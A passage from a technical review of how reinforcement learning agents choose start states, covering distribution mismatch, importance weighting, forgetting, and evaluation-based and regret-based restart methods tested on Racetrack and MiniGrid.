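where m is now the restart distribution, and d*(s) is the share of time that an optimal policy spends in s when it begins from the original starts. A small average can conceal a large missed opportunity in a state that training rarely covers. The ratio limits how much such a state can matter.

At a discount factor of 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000, so the guarantee is far too loose to predict an actual agent's performance. It is more useful as a guide to where training should start, which is in the states that a good policy passes through. Kakade and Langford suggest using prior knowledge about such states. Failure analysis selects states by a different criterion and may choose different ones. For example, an agent may fail badly in a side street that no good policy would enter from the original starts, and practising there does not help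 with the original objective. The argument for practising there is much stronger if cars actually start in that street.

Kakade and Langford also asked whether each update could improve performance from both the original and the broad starts. They concluded that it could not in general, but recommended mixing in some original starts because performance from those starts might then improve, with little downside.

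### The distribution mismatch coefficient

Later work calls the maximum of d*(s)/m(s) the *distribution mismatch coefficient*. Agarwal's team used it to derive an upper bound on the number of updates a simple policy-gradient method needs to get within a given distance of the best performance. The bound grows with the square of the coefficient. *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) points out that the coefficient is finite only if training starts cover every state the optimal policy visits. With uniform starts, the coefficient is at most the number of states.

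With a mixed start distribution, m(s) is at least (1 − p) · μ(s), so the coefficient is at most 1/(1 − p) times its original value. At p = 0.5, the coefficient at most doubles and the limit on the number of updates at most quadruples. The possible gain is much larger. Suppose an optimal policy spends 2 percent of its time in one hard state where only 0.01 percent of episodes start. The ratio there is 200, and suppose it is at most 3 everywhere else. If half the episodes start in the hard state, its ratio drops to 0.04, the others rise to at most 6, and the limit on updates shrinks by a factor of about 1,100. Starting *all* episodes in the hard state would make the coefficient infinite, because the other states the policy visits would have a start probability of zero.

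These results do not apply directly to the experiments. On the racetrack, every episode begins at velocity zero, so each moving state has a start probability of zero and the coefficient is infinite from the outset. One then has to compare d*(s) with the states the agent visits, which change as it learns. The limits also describe the worst case and assume exact gradients and a separate parameter for every state and action.

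Even in theory, some algorithms are less sensitive to the coefficient than others. Agarwal's team showed that the natural policy gradient, which rescales each update so that the visit frequency d(s) cancels out, needs a number of updates that doesn't depend on the coefficient. But this result assumes that the advantages are known exactly in every state, and an agent that learns from samples has to visit a state to estimate them. For policy classes that can't represent the right values exactly, the coefficient matters again because it multiplies the approximation error.

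Mismatch isn't always harmful. *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* (2025) notes that many leading algorithms already sample states from a different distribution than the theory requires. It derives a criterion for when the mismatch speeds up learning in the long run and when it slows learning down.

### Importance weighting

*Importance weighting* makes it possible to start episodes in one distribution and still optimise another. Each episode counts with a weight that depends on its start state:

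w(s) = μ(s) / m(s)

On average, the extra starts and the smaller weights cancel, because m(s) · w(s) · V(s) = μ(s) · V(s). In the example with regions A and B, half the episodes draw their start from B and half from the original distribution, so 49.5 percent of all starts are in A and 50.5 percent are in B. An episode from A has a weight of 0.99/0.495 = 2, and one from B has a weight of 0.01/0.505, or about 0.02. With these weights, X again scores 0.990 and Y scores 0.950.

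The method is particularly useful for measuring rare failures. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) reports a failure rate of about 3.6 in 10,000 for a controller of the four-legged robot Go2. Ordinary testing would need about 2,800 runs to see one failure and 280,000 to see a hundred. The paper therefore starts more test runs in critical states and weights the results, while keeping every start possible. If all the failures came from 0.1 percent of the starts, and the robot failed 36 percent of the time from there, beginning half the runs in those states would produce a failure about every six runs.

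When weights vary widely, a few heavily weighted episodes can also dominate the estimate. This is easy to control for start states drawn from a mixture, since no weight can exceed 1/(1 − p). It is much harder if the weights must also correct for different actions, because each step of the episode multiplies the weight by another factor. Kakade and Langford rejected importance weighting for their row of states because the weights would have to be exponentially large.

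König and colleagues, Marzari and colleagues, and Gros and colleagues (in their work on regret) train on the altered distribution without weights to correct for the changed start states. This is reasonable if the aim is local robustness, because weighting would reduce a rare region's influence to its small original level. With weighting, the agent would still have more data from B, and so a less noisy estimate of how to improve there, but a policy with limited capacity would still be pushed towards X.

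Start-state weights would also fail completely for some of these methods. If training begins in the middle of a drive, at a speed and position where no real episode starts, then μ(s) is zero, so the weight is zero and the episode is ignored. A correction would have to compare how often the agent visits each state under the two distributions, which is much harder to estimate.

In deep Q-learning, the target for Q(s, a) does not depend on where the episode began. If the agent kept a separate table entry for every state and action, and continued to try them all, the start distribution would not affect the final estimates. A network instead minimises its average error over the replay buffer, so new start states change which errors carry the most weight in that average.

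### Forgetting and the share of original starts

A network uses the same parameters for all states, so an update that improves steering in a dead-end street also slightly changes steering on the open road. Normally the next few episodes on the open road correct any damage. If few or no episodes go there, the damage accumulates and the agent forgets how to drive there.

Forgetting can look just like the compromise between X and Y, since performance in B rises and performance in A falls in both cases. But the policy class forces the compromise, while forgetting happens even when the network could handle both regions. Adding episodes from A again and continuing training can help distinguish the two. If performance in A recovers and performance in B stays good, the agent had only forgotten. If performance in B declines as A recovers, limited capacity is the more likely cause, although too little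 training can have the same effect.

The usual protection against forgetting is to keep some of the original starts. König's team cite forgetting as one reason for their even split. Gros's team multiply the priority of the original starts by a factor between 0.2 and 0.8, which increases as the agent's current performance from those starts gets worse. Marzari's team begin with a high share of failure starts and reduce it, so the agent can later relearn any skills it lost early on.

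It is unclear how many original starts are enough. König's team mainly compares p = 0.5 with p = 0, which measures the benefit of adding failure starts but not the harm of removing the original ones. Their CartPole policies lost more average return with failure starts than without, but the team says this was probably because the training episodes were shorter than those used to measure the return.

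Changing the start states also affects the critic, the second network in PPO. In principle V(s) does not depend on where episodes begin, but the critic was trained on the states reached from the old start states, and its estimates in the new ones may be poor. Because PPO uses these estimates to evaluate every action, a bad critic can push the policy in the wrong direction when the start states change. König's team therefore discard the old critic and train a new one from scratch in each round of fine-tuning.

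## Weighting start regions by measured performance

The most direct response to a policy that fails more often from some start states than from others is to begin more episodes in the worse ones, in proportion to how badly it does there. A group at Saarland University developed this idea. Meerkamp built a first version for Racetrack in a master's thesis, *Deep Statistical Model Refinement* (2020). A conference paper followed in 2021, and the 2023 article *DSMC Evaluation Stages* (DSMC stands for deep statistical model checking) extended the method to more learning algorithms and to MiniGrid.

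### The training loop

In the 2023 version, training alternates with evaluation stages:

1. Train the agent in the ordinary way for 10,000 episodes.
2. Pause, and simulate the current policy many times from one state in each region of the start set.
3. Convert each result into an evaluation value E between 0 (worst) and 1 (best), and compute new priorities from these values.
4. Train for another 10,000 episodes with the new priorities, then go back to the second step.

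The loop runs for ten evaluation stages on Racetrack, with 110,000 training episodes in total, and three on MiniGrid, with 40,000. The initial training is necessary because a nearly untrained agent does badly everywhere, so measuring its performance would reveal little about where to practise (Müller, 2022, *DSMC Evaluation Stages with Restart*).

The method requires a *partition* of the start set, in which every possible start state belongs to exactly one region. The program simulates one state from each region, called its *representative*. On Racetrack, each free cell with the car at velocity zero is its own region, so the representative is the only state in the region. Each cell gets 738 runs, enough for an error of at most 0.05 with 95 percent confidence.

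If the measured property is the probability of reaching the goal, E is that probability. A return has to be rescaled. For example, if the worst possible return is −50 and the best is 100, a return of 40 gives E = (40 + 50)/150 = 0.6.

Meerkamp measured much more often, after every 1,000 episodes. Four consecutive measurements in the thesis show that individual cells could go from good to bad, or back, within 1,000 episodes. With 10,000 episodes between measurements, the priorities are therefore probably out of date for some cells most of the time, but the loop needs only a tenth as many simulations per training episode.

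### From evaluation values to start probabilities

The *evaluation-based initial distribution* (EID) changes where episodes begin. Let β(i) be the original probability of starting in region i. After an evaluation stage, the new probability is

m(i) = (1 − E(i) + eₚ) · β(i) / Σ (1 − E(j) + eₚ) · β(j)

where the sum runs over all regions j. The term 1 − E(i) is the measured shortfall, and eₚ is a small constant, set to 0.2 in the 2023 experiments. Once the program has picked a region, it draws a start state from it with equal probabilities.

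If three regions have equal original probabilities and evaluation values of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, then with eₚ = 0.2 their weights are 0.3, 0.7 and 1.1. Dividing each weight by their sum, 2.1, gives the new start probabilities.

| Evaluation value | Original probability | New probability, eₚ = 0.2 | New probability, eₚ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.333 | 0.143 | 0.067 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
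| 0.1 | 0.333 | 0.524 | 0.600 |

Meerkamp's formula and the 2021 version had no such constant. Without it, a region with a perfect evaluation value gets no starts until the next measurement, and the agent may forget how to drive there. The team added the constant because it made training more stable and prevented this forgetting.

The constant eₚ also limits how far the start distribution can move. Weights range from 0.2 to 1.2, so a region always keeps at least a sixth of its original probability and never gets more than six times as much. In the earlier example of a map with 200 cells, ten of them in a dead-end street, the agent reached the goal with probability 0.95 from the ordinary cells and 0.05 from the street. EID would raise the street's share of the starts from 5 percent to about 19 percent, compared with 50 percent if eₚ were 0. If practice then raised the street's success probability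 to 0.60, the next evaluation stage would cut its share to about 11 percent.

The upper limit is harmless on Racetrack, where all cells are equally likely starts, but it is a serious restriction if the dangerous starts are rare. *DSMC Evaluation Stages* motivates the method with the example of a child running in front of a car. If one drive in 10,000 began in such a situation, EID with these settings would raise that to at most six in 10,000. A designer who wants more practice on these rare starts has to replace β with a flatter distribution.

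### Reweighting stored experience

*Evaluation-based prioritised replay* (EPR) uses the same measurements but leaves the start distribution alone. It changes which records the agent draws from its replay buffer when it learns. Each record carries a label for the region where its episode began, and its priority is

δ = (1 − E + eₚ)^α

The chance of drawing a record is proportional to its priority δ. The exponent α sets how strongly the EID weight affects the priority. When α is 0, all records are equally likely, and when it is 1, the priority equals the EID weight. The program updates the priorities of all records in the buffer after every evaluation stage.

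The idea comes from prioritised experience replay, a common refinement of deep Q-learning that samples records more often when the network's estimate for them was far off. Prioritised replay usually includes importance weights to compensate for this uneven sampling, but Müller notes that EPR leaves them out.

Each record is judged by where its episode began, not by where the car was at the time, because the evaluation stage measures only start states and the car is moving in most records. Meerkamp tried using the car's current cell and ignoring its speed, but dropped the idea because it often favoured records from which the agent learned little.

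If the evaluation values stayed fixed, EID and EPR would eventually give a region's records about the same share of the training batches, since both multiply that share by the same weight. EPR changes the share immediately because it reweights the entire buffer, but it reuses old drives, some of them from a much worse policy. EID collects new drives with the current policy, but these take another 10,000 episodes after the first evaluation stage to make up half of the episodes in the buffer. EPR also requires a replay buffer, so it can't be used with PPO or most other policy-gradient methods.

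Neither method ensures that the worst region supplies the most training records, because failed episodes are often short. Suppose episodes from the three regions in the table average 30, 20 and 5 steps, with the shortest coming from the worst region because the car soon crashes. With uniform starts, the worst region would supply 9 percent of the records. Either method would raise its share to 19 percent, still less than that of either other region.

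### Measuring something other than the reward

An evaluation stage can measure a different property from the one the reward expresses. Müller shows why this is needed with two drives on a map called Barto-big. One car speeds close to the walls and reaches the goal in 29 steps, for a return of 75.5. The other keeps to the middle of the road and takes 37 steps, for a return of 69.6. An engineer would prefer the careful driver, but the fast one earns more reward. With Müller's crash penalty of 20, the fast style would still have the higher expected return if it crashed in up to about 6 percent of drives and the careful style never crashed.

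On a small map with 50 percent noise, Meerkamp tried the obvious remedy of giving a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else, with no discounting. The agent learned to drive reasonably well, then lost the skill completely within a few thousand episodes and never recovered it. Meerkamp's explanation is that without discounting, the correct estimate for a state is the probability of reaching the goal from there, which is almost the same for neighbouring cells and for most actions, so small errors in the network determine which action looks best. One car that started a single cell from the goal drove away from it, and others shuttled back and forth. The agent also failed with each of three rules that stopped the car from repeating itself, the strictest of which banned it from almost every cell it had already visited.

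Evaluation stages avoid this problem because their measurements don't have to guide learning at each step. The agent still learns from the discounted reward, while the probability of reaching the goal determines where it practises. *DSMC Evaluation Stages* tests two versions of each method, one that measures the return and one that measures the goal probability.

Measuring the return also makes distant cells look weak, because later rewards are discounted. Suppose a perfect driver needs 20 steps to reach the goal from one cell and 60 from another, and returns range from −50 to 100. The evaluation values are then about 0.88 and 0.70, so the distant cell gets almost 60 percent more starts even though the driver cannot improve from either. The probability of reaching the goal would be 1 for both cells.

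The choice of property affects only where the agent practises, so it cannot fix a faulty reward. Measuring the goal probability can correct failures that come from too little practice, but the agent will still prefer the fast style of driving. It is also unclear how much the choice of property matters in the experiments, because the article's charts of goal probability compare the goal-based versions with ordinary deep Q-learning, with and without prioritised replay, but not with the return-based versions.

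### Results on the racetracks

Meerkamp's thesis has the most detailed figures. For each map, Meerkamp trained one agent with uniform starts and then continued its training in several ways, ten times each with different random seeds. One version kept the uniform starts, and another weighted the starts by measured failure. Meerkamp evaluated both after every 1,000 episodes and kept the network with the highest average goal probability from each training run. A final measurement with 26,492 runs per cell then reduced the advantage of networks that had been lucky in the earlier evaluation.

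The table gives the average probability of reaching the goal, in percent. Meerkamp chose the hard regions by hand and computed the best possible values with an exact model checker.

| Map and noise | Hard regions, uniform starts | Hard regions, weighted starts | Hard regions, best possible | Whole map, uniform starts | Whole map, weighted starts | Whole map, best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
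| Barto-big, 50% | 90.3 | 90.8 | 97.1 | 95.8 | 95.7 | 98.9 |
| Ring, 50% | 87.8 | 89.3 | 96.5 | 93.2 | 93.4 | 98.2 |
| Narrow alley, 10% | 32.9 | 74.1 | 79.8 | 97.4 | 98.6 | 99.4 |
| River, 50% | 46.1 | 58.1 | 89.2 | 82.0 | 84.7 | 96.7 |
| Maze, 10% | 59.8 | 86.5 | 96.0 | 87.1 | 93.0 | 97.4 |

The improvement in the hard regions ranged from half a percentage point on Barto-big to 41 points on the narrow alley. Weighted starts closed most of the gap to the best possible value on the alley and Maze, but little more than a quarter of it on River. Some of the remaining gap may be due to the reward, since the agents maximised discounted return rather than goal probability.

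The narrow alley shows most clearly how the method works. The map has a long, easy road and a short, zigzag passage where the car must stop after every one-cell move. With 10 percent noise, one stop in ten fails and the car crashes. From the middle of the passage the car needs five successful stops, so even a perfect driver gets out only 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, of the time. With uniform starts, few episodes began in the passage and many of those ended after a single action, so the replay buffer contained almost nothing about it, and the agent kept losing what it had learned there. With weighted starts, the agent consistently found a way out.

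Barto-big has only one route to the goal, so the car has to pass through the same difficult stretch wherever it starts. An agent trained from uniformly sampled starts therefore already gets plenty of practice there. Weighting the starts improved performance slightly in the hard regions, but it gave the agent less practice on the final straight, where performance fell a little.

Meerkamp's choice of maps somewhat favours the method. In the first experiments, on an existing map called Barto-small, the goal probability was 92.7 percent with uniform starts and 92.8 percent with weighted starts, and the best possible was 95.4 percent. Meerkamp then designed the alley, River and Maze so that differences could show up. This is a reasonable way to study a mechanism, but it doesn't show how often real tasks have neglected dead ends. The ten runs for each method also shared one initial agent, so they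 don't show how much the results depend on early training.

Another version in the thesis weighted both the starts and the replay buffer, which roughly squares the weights. Without the small constant, the three regions in the example would get 1, 23 and 76 percent of the practice (for episodes of equal length). On Maze, this version did worse than weighted starts alone, with 84.8 percent in the hard regions and 92.1 percent over the whole map. Meerkamp suspected that the agent had practised the hard regions so much that it could no longer drive the rest of the route. On River and the alley, the double weighting raised performance in the hard regions by another one or two points and slightly lowered the average for the whole map.

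The 2021 and 2023 versions used Barto-big, River and Maze, with the same noise levels as in the thesis. They compared EID and EPR with deep Q-learning, with and without ordinary prioritised replay. Their main measure of local robustness was the variance of the return across cells, which is low when the car does about equally well from every cell. In the 2021 version, the variance fell by up to about 50 percent, with clear gains on Maze and River but none over plain deep Q-learning on Barto-big. In the 2023 version, it fell by up to about 40 percent, most clearly on Maze.

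A car that crashes from every cell has a variance close to zero, so low variance alone does not show that a policy is good. But the average return also rose slightly, so the returns did not become more even just because the good cells got worse. The average goal probability rose on Maze and River, in most cases by more in the dead ends, but not on Barto-big. Counts of the cells visited during training on River support the proposed explanation, since both EID and EPR concentrated on the difficult parts of the map.

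### Other algorithms and MiniGrid

The 2023 article also tested dueling deep Q-learning, which estimates the value of a state separately from the advantage of each action. On Maze, the goal probability changed little on average but clearly improved in the hard regions, as the return had.

All the agents trained with advantage actor-critic (A2C), a policy-gradient method, performed much worse than those trained with deep Q-learning. The article attributes this to the sparse reward, since policy-gradient methods tend to struggle with such rewards. On Maze, plain A2C learned to reach the goal only from nearby cells. EID enlarged this area, but the car still failed from most of the map. When evaluation stages measured the goal probability, EID clearly improved A2C on Barto-big, where it had not helped deep Q-learning, and made little difference on River.

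Another reason follows from the EID formula. Suppose an agent always succeeds from 10 percent of the cells and always fails from the other 90 percent. With eₚ = 0.2, the failing cells get 98 percent of the starts, up from 90, so the agent practises each of them only slightly more often. A cell just outside the solved area also gets no more weight than one at the far end of the map, although it would be much more useful because a car that starts there has some chance of finding the goal. Weighting by failure works best when an agent already succeeds in most places.

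MiniGrid has six moving obstacles but no speed or slippery ground, and its hard regions are the narrow passages and the cells furthest from the goal. With ordinary deep Q-learning, EID and EPR improved both the return and the goal probability, especially in these regions. The dueling version had less room for improvement. Both methods raised its average return slightly, but EPR raised its average goal probability significantly while EID lowered it a little. Both methods helped in the hard regions, and EPR helped more.

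These results make it unlikely that the effect is specific to one map or one form of Q-learning. But the two environments are similar, since both are small grids in which the agent has to reach a goal without hitting anything.

### Best runs and uncounted simulations

The 2021 version reports averages over several training runs, while the 2023 version reports the best result from several. This difference is important because deep reinforcement learning results depend heavily on the random seed. If one method scores 80 in four runs and 90 in a fifth, and another scores 85 every time, the first has the better best run but the worse average. A best run shows that a method can produce a good policy, but not what an engineer should expect from a single attempt, and the article gives no measure of the spread between runs. The team used matching seeds so that all methods went through the same first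 10,000 episodes, which removes one source of luck.

For this reason, the 2021 averages and the tables in Meerkamp's thesis are better evidence of the typical gain, although the 2023 article is broader in scope. The largest variance reduction fell from about 50 to 40 percent, but the constant eₚ, the reporting and the runs had all changed, so the fall doesn't mean the method got worse.

All the compared methods had the same number of training episodes, but this number excludes the simulations run in the evaluation stages. The article doesn't state how many simulations it used, so the totals here are estimates based on the size of the maps. Maze has 606 possible start cells, so one evaluation stage takes 606 × 738 = 447,228 runs, as Meerkamp also calculates. Ten stages take about 4.5 million runs, roughly 41 times the 110,000 training episodes. The settings in the regret study by Gros and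 colleagues suggest that River has 509 cells, which would mean about 3.8 million runs. On MiniGrid, three stages on a grid with 100 start cells would take about 221,000 runs, compared with 40,000 training episodes.

The difference in computing time is much smaller, since an evaluation run involves no learning and many can run in parallel. On a 12-core processor, one evaluation stage on Maze took Meerkamp about 230 seconds, and 1,000 training episodes took about 40. At those speeds, the 2023 schedule would take about 4,400 seconds for training and 2,300 for evaluation. An agent without evaluation stages could train for nearly 170,000 episodes in the same total time, and would be a fairer comparison for anyone whose main constraint is computing time. EPR also has to update its priorities, which takes longer as the buffer fills. Meerkamp's unoptimised program took about two minutes to do this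 at the end of a run with 100 evaluation stages.

Measuring less precisely, with 100 runs per cell, would reduce a stage on Maze to 60,600 runs, but the error could be as large as 0.14 at the same confidence. A cell with a true value of 0.1 would still get a weight close to 1.1. Meerkamp argues that even the existing errors matter little, because the program repeats the measurements and the buffer keeps episodes from all rounds, so random errors tend to even out.

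The evaluations show which of the networks saved during training is the best, a benefit that the training budget also leaves out. They are more reliable for this than the training return, which can be high just because many recent episodes happened to begin near the goal. Meerkamp selected networks the same way for the agents with uniform starts, so the gains in the table come from the weighting and not from better selection.

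### One representative per region

In the MiniGrid experiments, each region is a grid cell and includes all four directions the agent can face and every arrangement of the obstacles. If 50 other cells are free, six obstacles can occupy them in almost 16 million ways. The method defines one of these states as representative of the whole region, even though an agent with an open path ahead may have very different prospects from one with an obstacle directly in front of it.

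Suppose a region consists of two equally likely states, from which the agent succeeds with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. If the easy state is the representative, the region gets a weight of 0.3, although the agent's average performance there would give it 0.7. The agent still practices from the hard state, because the program draws starts from the whole region, but less than half as often as it should. If the program keeps the same representative throughout training, this error doesn't average out the way random measurement error does.

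A simple correction would be to draw a new state from the region for every evaluation run. This would give an unbiased estimate of the region's average without adding runs. But the average of 0.5 would still hide the state from which the agent nearly always fails. Evaluation stages were meant to solve the same problem on a larger scale.

Smaller regions hide fewer differences between start states, but evaluating them takes more runs. Small regions are practical on a racetrack because the car always starts at rest, so only its position needs to be divided. CartPole has four continuous state variables, and dividing each into ten intervals would give 10,000 regions and require 7.4 million runs per evaluation stage. *DSMC Evaluation Stages* suggests dividing the start set by physical location where possible, or by ranges of the state variables, but leaves open how large the regions should be.

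Regions of unequal size cause another problem. The article computes a region's original probability β from the probability of its representative, not from the total over all its states. Suppose five start states are equally likely, and one region contains four of them while the other contains one. The regions should have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, but the formula gives 0.5 to each. The start distribution would then shift even if the agent did equally well everywhere. This has no effect on Racetrack, where every region is a single state, or on a grid where every cell has the same number of states. In other tasks, a designer should add the probabilities within each region.

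### When the start set is small

Even a perfect partition helps only if the possible starts cover the difficult parts of the task. Müller tested EID on a version of River in which the car could start only on the starting line. After training, the agent reached a goal from there 80 percent of the time. Training had concentrated on the left side of the map, where the agent needed it least. The agent drove well on the far left and badly in most other places.

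EID could not correct this, because the cells where the agent failed were not in its start set. It could only choose between neighbouring cells on the starting line, and a car can take much the same routes from any of them. With a single start state, EID would have nothing to reweight.

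## Weighting by possible improvement and restarting in visited states

Weighting start states by measured failure has another weakness besides the small start set. It keeps sending the agent to places where no policy does well. In the middle of Meerkamp's narrow alley, for example, even a perfect driver gets out only 59 percent of the time. With eₚ = 0.2, that cell would have a weight of 0.61 for a perfect driver, about three times the weight of a cell from which the car always succeeds, although the driver has nothing left to learn in either.

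Müller dealt with the small set of start states by letting episodes begin in states the agent had already visited. Gros and colleagues then added an estimate of how much the agent could still improve from each state.

### Gathering start states during training

Müller's method stores some of the states the agent passes through as candidates. Every 10,000 episodes, it selects the best candidates, at most one for every four free cells on the map, and evaluates the current policy from each. If there are too few new candidates, it also uses older ones. The selected states serve as extra start states until the next selection. Because the agent has visited all these states, an episode can begin with the car already moving without creating an impossible situation.

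The thesis compares four selection rules. The last column shows where the selected states were when the only other restriction was one state per cell.

| Rule | States it prefers | Typical location |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Any visited state, with equal chance | Wherever the agent drives most |
| Crash | The state five steps before a crash, in cells where this happens often | On the direct route to the goal |
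| Value | States where the network's estimate of V drops most in the next step | Mostly on the direct route to the goal |
| Novelty | States unlike those the agent has seen before | In rarely visited areas |

The novelty rule uses two neural networks that start with random weights. The first never changes, and the second learns to predict the first network's output in the states the agent visits. The prediction error is large in unfamiliar states and shrinks as they become familiar.

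The best candidates tend to be close together, so a distance rule spreads the selected states over the map. The loosest version allows one state per cell, and two others favour one state per block of four or nine cells. The strictest repeatedly adds the candidate farthest from all those already selected, based on both position and speed. On Maze, when the only restriction was one state per cell, the crash rule selected states concentrated in a few areas, and the agent never reached the goal line.

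In early experiments, starting too many episodes from the extra start states made the agent forget how to drive from the original ones. Müller therefore introduced a factor ψ, equal to the agent's average evaluation value from the original starts but never below 0.2 or above 0.8. The program multiplies the priority of the extra start states by ψ and that of the original ones by 1 − ψ. If the agent does worse from the original starts, ψ falls and training shifts back towards them. Without the lower limit, an agent that never reached the goal from the original starts would have a ψ of zero and could never begin an episode closer to the goal.

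Keeping ψ up to date takes many simulations. The program measured each original start every 100 episodes using 738 runs, which is more than seven evaluation runs per start for every training episode.

### What the extra start states achieved

Müller trained 510 agents to maximise the probability of reaching the goal from the starting line. The clearest result came from Hansen-bigger, a long track that alternates between straight and winding stretches. Deep Q-learning did not learn to reach the goal there, with or without prioritised replay. With extra start states, the best agents under each of the four selection rules reached it with high probability.

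The gains were smaller elsewhere. On Maze, changing where episodes begin improved on deep Q-learning by at most 3 percent, and reweighting the replay buffer improved on prioritised replay by up to 15 percent. River-deadend left little room for improvement because a car can reach a goal from the starting line by driving roughly straight.

These figures are for the best agents. For each selection rule, Müller could pick the best of 20 agents, from five training runs with each of four distance rules, but each ordinary method had only five agents. The best of 20 will usually beat the best of five even if the methods are equally good, so the small gains are weak evidence. Luck can't explain the result on Hansen-bigger, where the two ordinary agents had average success probabilities of 1 and 7 percent over the whole map.

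No selection rule was best everywhere. Most of the best agents used one of the wider distance rules, and Müller concluded that the selection rule mattered little as long as the states were far enough apart. Randomly selected states often worked about as well as states shortly before a crash, which weakens the case for looking specifically at failures.

PPO still failed with this method. Even with 400,000 episodes, four times as many as deep Q-learning had, no PPO agent learned to reach the goal from the starting line on Maze or Hansen-bigger. Two agents on Hansen-bigger learned to reach the goal from nearby cells, but further training did not extend this skill back to the starting line. On River-deadend, most agents learned to drive in a straight line and then stopped improving, probably because learning to turn would at first have caused more crashes.

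### RARE step by step

Gros and colleagues developed the idea into RARE, short for "regret and state restoration in evaluation-based deep reinforcement learning". It keeps an *archive* of visited states and works as follows:

1. Choose a start state from the original starts and the archive.
2. Load it into the simulator and run an episode.
3. Test each visited state for relevance, and save the relevant ones for the next archive.
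4. Train the network on records from the replay buffer, and go back to the first step.
5. After 10,000 episodes, merge the saved states with the old archive and reduce the result to a fixed size.
6. Simulate the current policy many times from every archived state and every original start.
7. Estimate the regret of each state, compute new priorities, and resume training.

One relevance test is the novelty measure from Müller's thesis. The other compares the network's estimates before and after a step:

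|V(s) − (V(s′) + r)|

Here r is the reward for the step from s to s′. A large difference is supposed to show that the network has a poor estimate of V(s), but it can also be due to chance. Suppose a car will reach the goal on its next step with probability 0.5 and crash otherwise. With this study's rewards of 100 and −20, the correct value is 40. Even if the network estimates this value perfectly, the test gives 60 whichever outcome occurs. On slippery ground, the test will therefore keep selecting moments when the outcome is random, long after the network has learned their values.

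The program reduces the archive either by grouping similar states and keeping the most relevant one from each group, or by using Müller's strictest distance rule. On Maze, 151 states remain. Measuring them takes 151 × 738 = 111,438 runs, about a quarter of the runs needed to measure every cell.

### Estimating how much better the agent could do

The *regret* of a state is the gap between the best achievable performance from there and the current policy's performance. RARE applies this to the evaluation value E. The best achievable value is unknown, so the program substitutes the best value it has measured so far in that state or in similar ones:

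R̂(s) = E_best(s) − E(s)

Two states count as similar if the numbers describing them, such as position and velocity, are close. If the program has never measured a similar state, it sets E_best to 1, which gives new states a high priority. The estimate is modelled on MaxMC, which Jiang, Dennis and others used in 2021 to choose training environments.

Suppose the agent has a value of 0.40 in state 1, where the best known value is 0.45, and 0.60 in state 2, where the best known value is 0.95. If eₚ = 0.2 and we ignore the factor ψ, the two weightings give opposite results.

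| | Current value | Best known value | Weight by low score | Share | Weight by regret | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 57% | 0.25 | 31% |
| State 2 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 43% | 0.55 | 69% |

Low-score weighting favours state 1 because the agent does worse there. Regret weighting favours state 2 because the agent could apparently gain 0.35 there, compared with 0.05 in state 1. If the best known values are close to the best achievable ones, practising in state 2 is more useful.

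The regret estimate fails for a state that the agent has never solved. At the first measurement, the state has a value of 0 and no similar state has a record, so its estimated regret is 1 and its weight is 1.2. If the agent still fails every time at the next measurement, the best known value is 0, so the estimated regret falls to 0 and the weight falls to 0.2, the same as for a state that the agent has mastered. The true regret could still be close to 1, because the agent has had only 10,000 episodes, spread over the whole archive and the original starts, to make progress there. Low-score weighting would have kept the weight at 1.2.

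The same problem arises in states where practice is working. If the measured values rise from 0.2 to 0.4 and then to 0.6, each new value is the best so far, so the estimated regret is 0 from the second measurement on. For any state with an earlier record, the estimate is positive only if the agent previously did better there or in a similar state. The estimate therefore detects forgetting well but is much less reliable as a measure of possible improvement.

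Success in one state raises the best known value for similar states, which can correct an estimate of regret that was too low but can also make it too high. For example, a car directly in front of a wall at speed 1 can still stop if its brakes work, while a car in the same cell at speed 2 is certain to crash. If the program treats these states as similar, the second can have a high estimated regret for the rest of training, and the agent will keep practising from a state where it can't avoid crashing. On maps small enough for an exact calculation, as in Meerkamp's thesis, using the true best value would avoid both errors.

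### The printed formula and the original starts

For the version of RARE that changes where episodes begin, Gros and colleagues give the start probability as

p(s) = c(s) · (R̂(s) + eₚ) / Σ (1 − R̂(s′) + eₚ)

where c(s) is 1 − ψ for an original start and ψ for an archived state, and the sum runs over both groups. The numerator rises with regret, but the terms in the denominator fall with it. In the example above, the denominator is 1.15 + 0.85 = 2.00. Without the factor c, the two probabilities would be 0.125 and 0.275, which add up to 0.40 instead of 1.

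The 2024 workshop version by Gros and colleagues has the same formula, so it does not resolve the error. Müller's formula has 1 − E + eₚ in both places, so the error plausibly arose when someone replaced E with R̂ in the denominator without removing the "1 −". The error need not have affected the experiments, because a program that draws states in proportion to their weights divides by the actual sum of those weights, which cancels any common denominator.

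The number of episodes the original starts receive matters more. Suppose there are two original starts and 151 archived states, all with the same regret. If the program rescales all the weights together, the original starts get 1.3 percent of episodes (2 out of 153) when ψ is 0.5, and only 5 percent when ψ is at its minimum of 0.2. If it rescales each group separately, they get 50 percent and 80 percent, respectively. ψ is meant to prevent forgetting, which suggests separate rescaling, but the printed sum covers both groups.

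The version of RARE that reweights the replay buffer avoids this ambiguity. Half of its episodes begin in an original start state and half in a randomly chosen archived state, and the regret estimate affects only how often the agent learns from each record in the buffer. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) describes a similar fixed split for a program that learns games by playing against itself. Each game begins in the normal opening position with probability λ, and otherwise in a position drawn at random from an archive of earlier games.

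### Go-Explore and returning without a reset

RARE borrows the archive from Go-Explore, which Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, designed for tasks where rewards are hard to find. They argue that agents explore badly because they can lose track of a promising area, or because their random exploratory actions can prevent them from getting back there. Go-Explore stores one state from each group of similar states, returns to one of them by loading it into the simulator, and only then starts to explore with random actions. In one test, a simulated robot arm had to put an object on a shelf. PPO received no reward in a billion frames, but Go-Explore learned to do the task in 99 percent of trials.

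This exploration produces recorded sequences of actions, which would soon fail on slippery ground. A second phase therefore trains a policy on the best recordings, and also changes the start states. The agent first starts just before the end of a successful recording. Once it succeeds reliably from there, the start moves one step earlier.

Go-Explore differs from RARE mainly in which states it chooses. It prioritizes states it has rarely visited, regardless of how well the agent does there. A bend where the car has crashed a thousand times would have low priority in Go-Explore, but high priority in RARE if the agent had ever done much better on that bend or a similar one. RARE also follows the policy it is training, so it needs no second phase.

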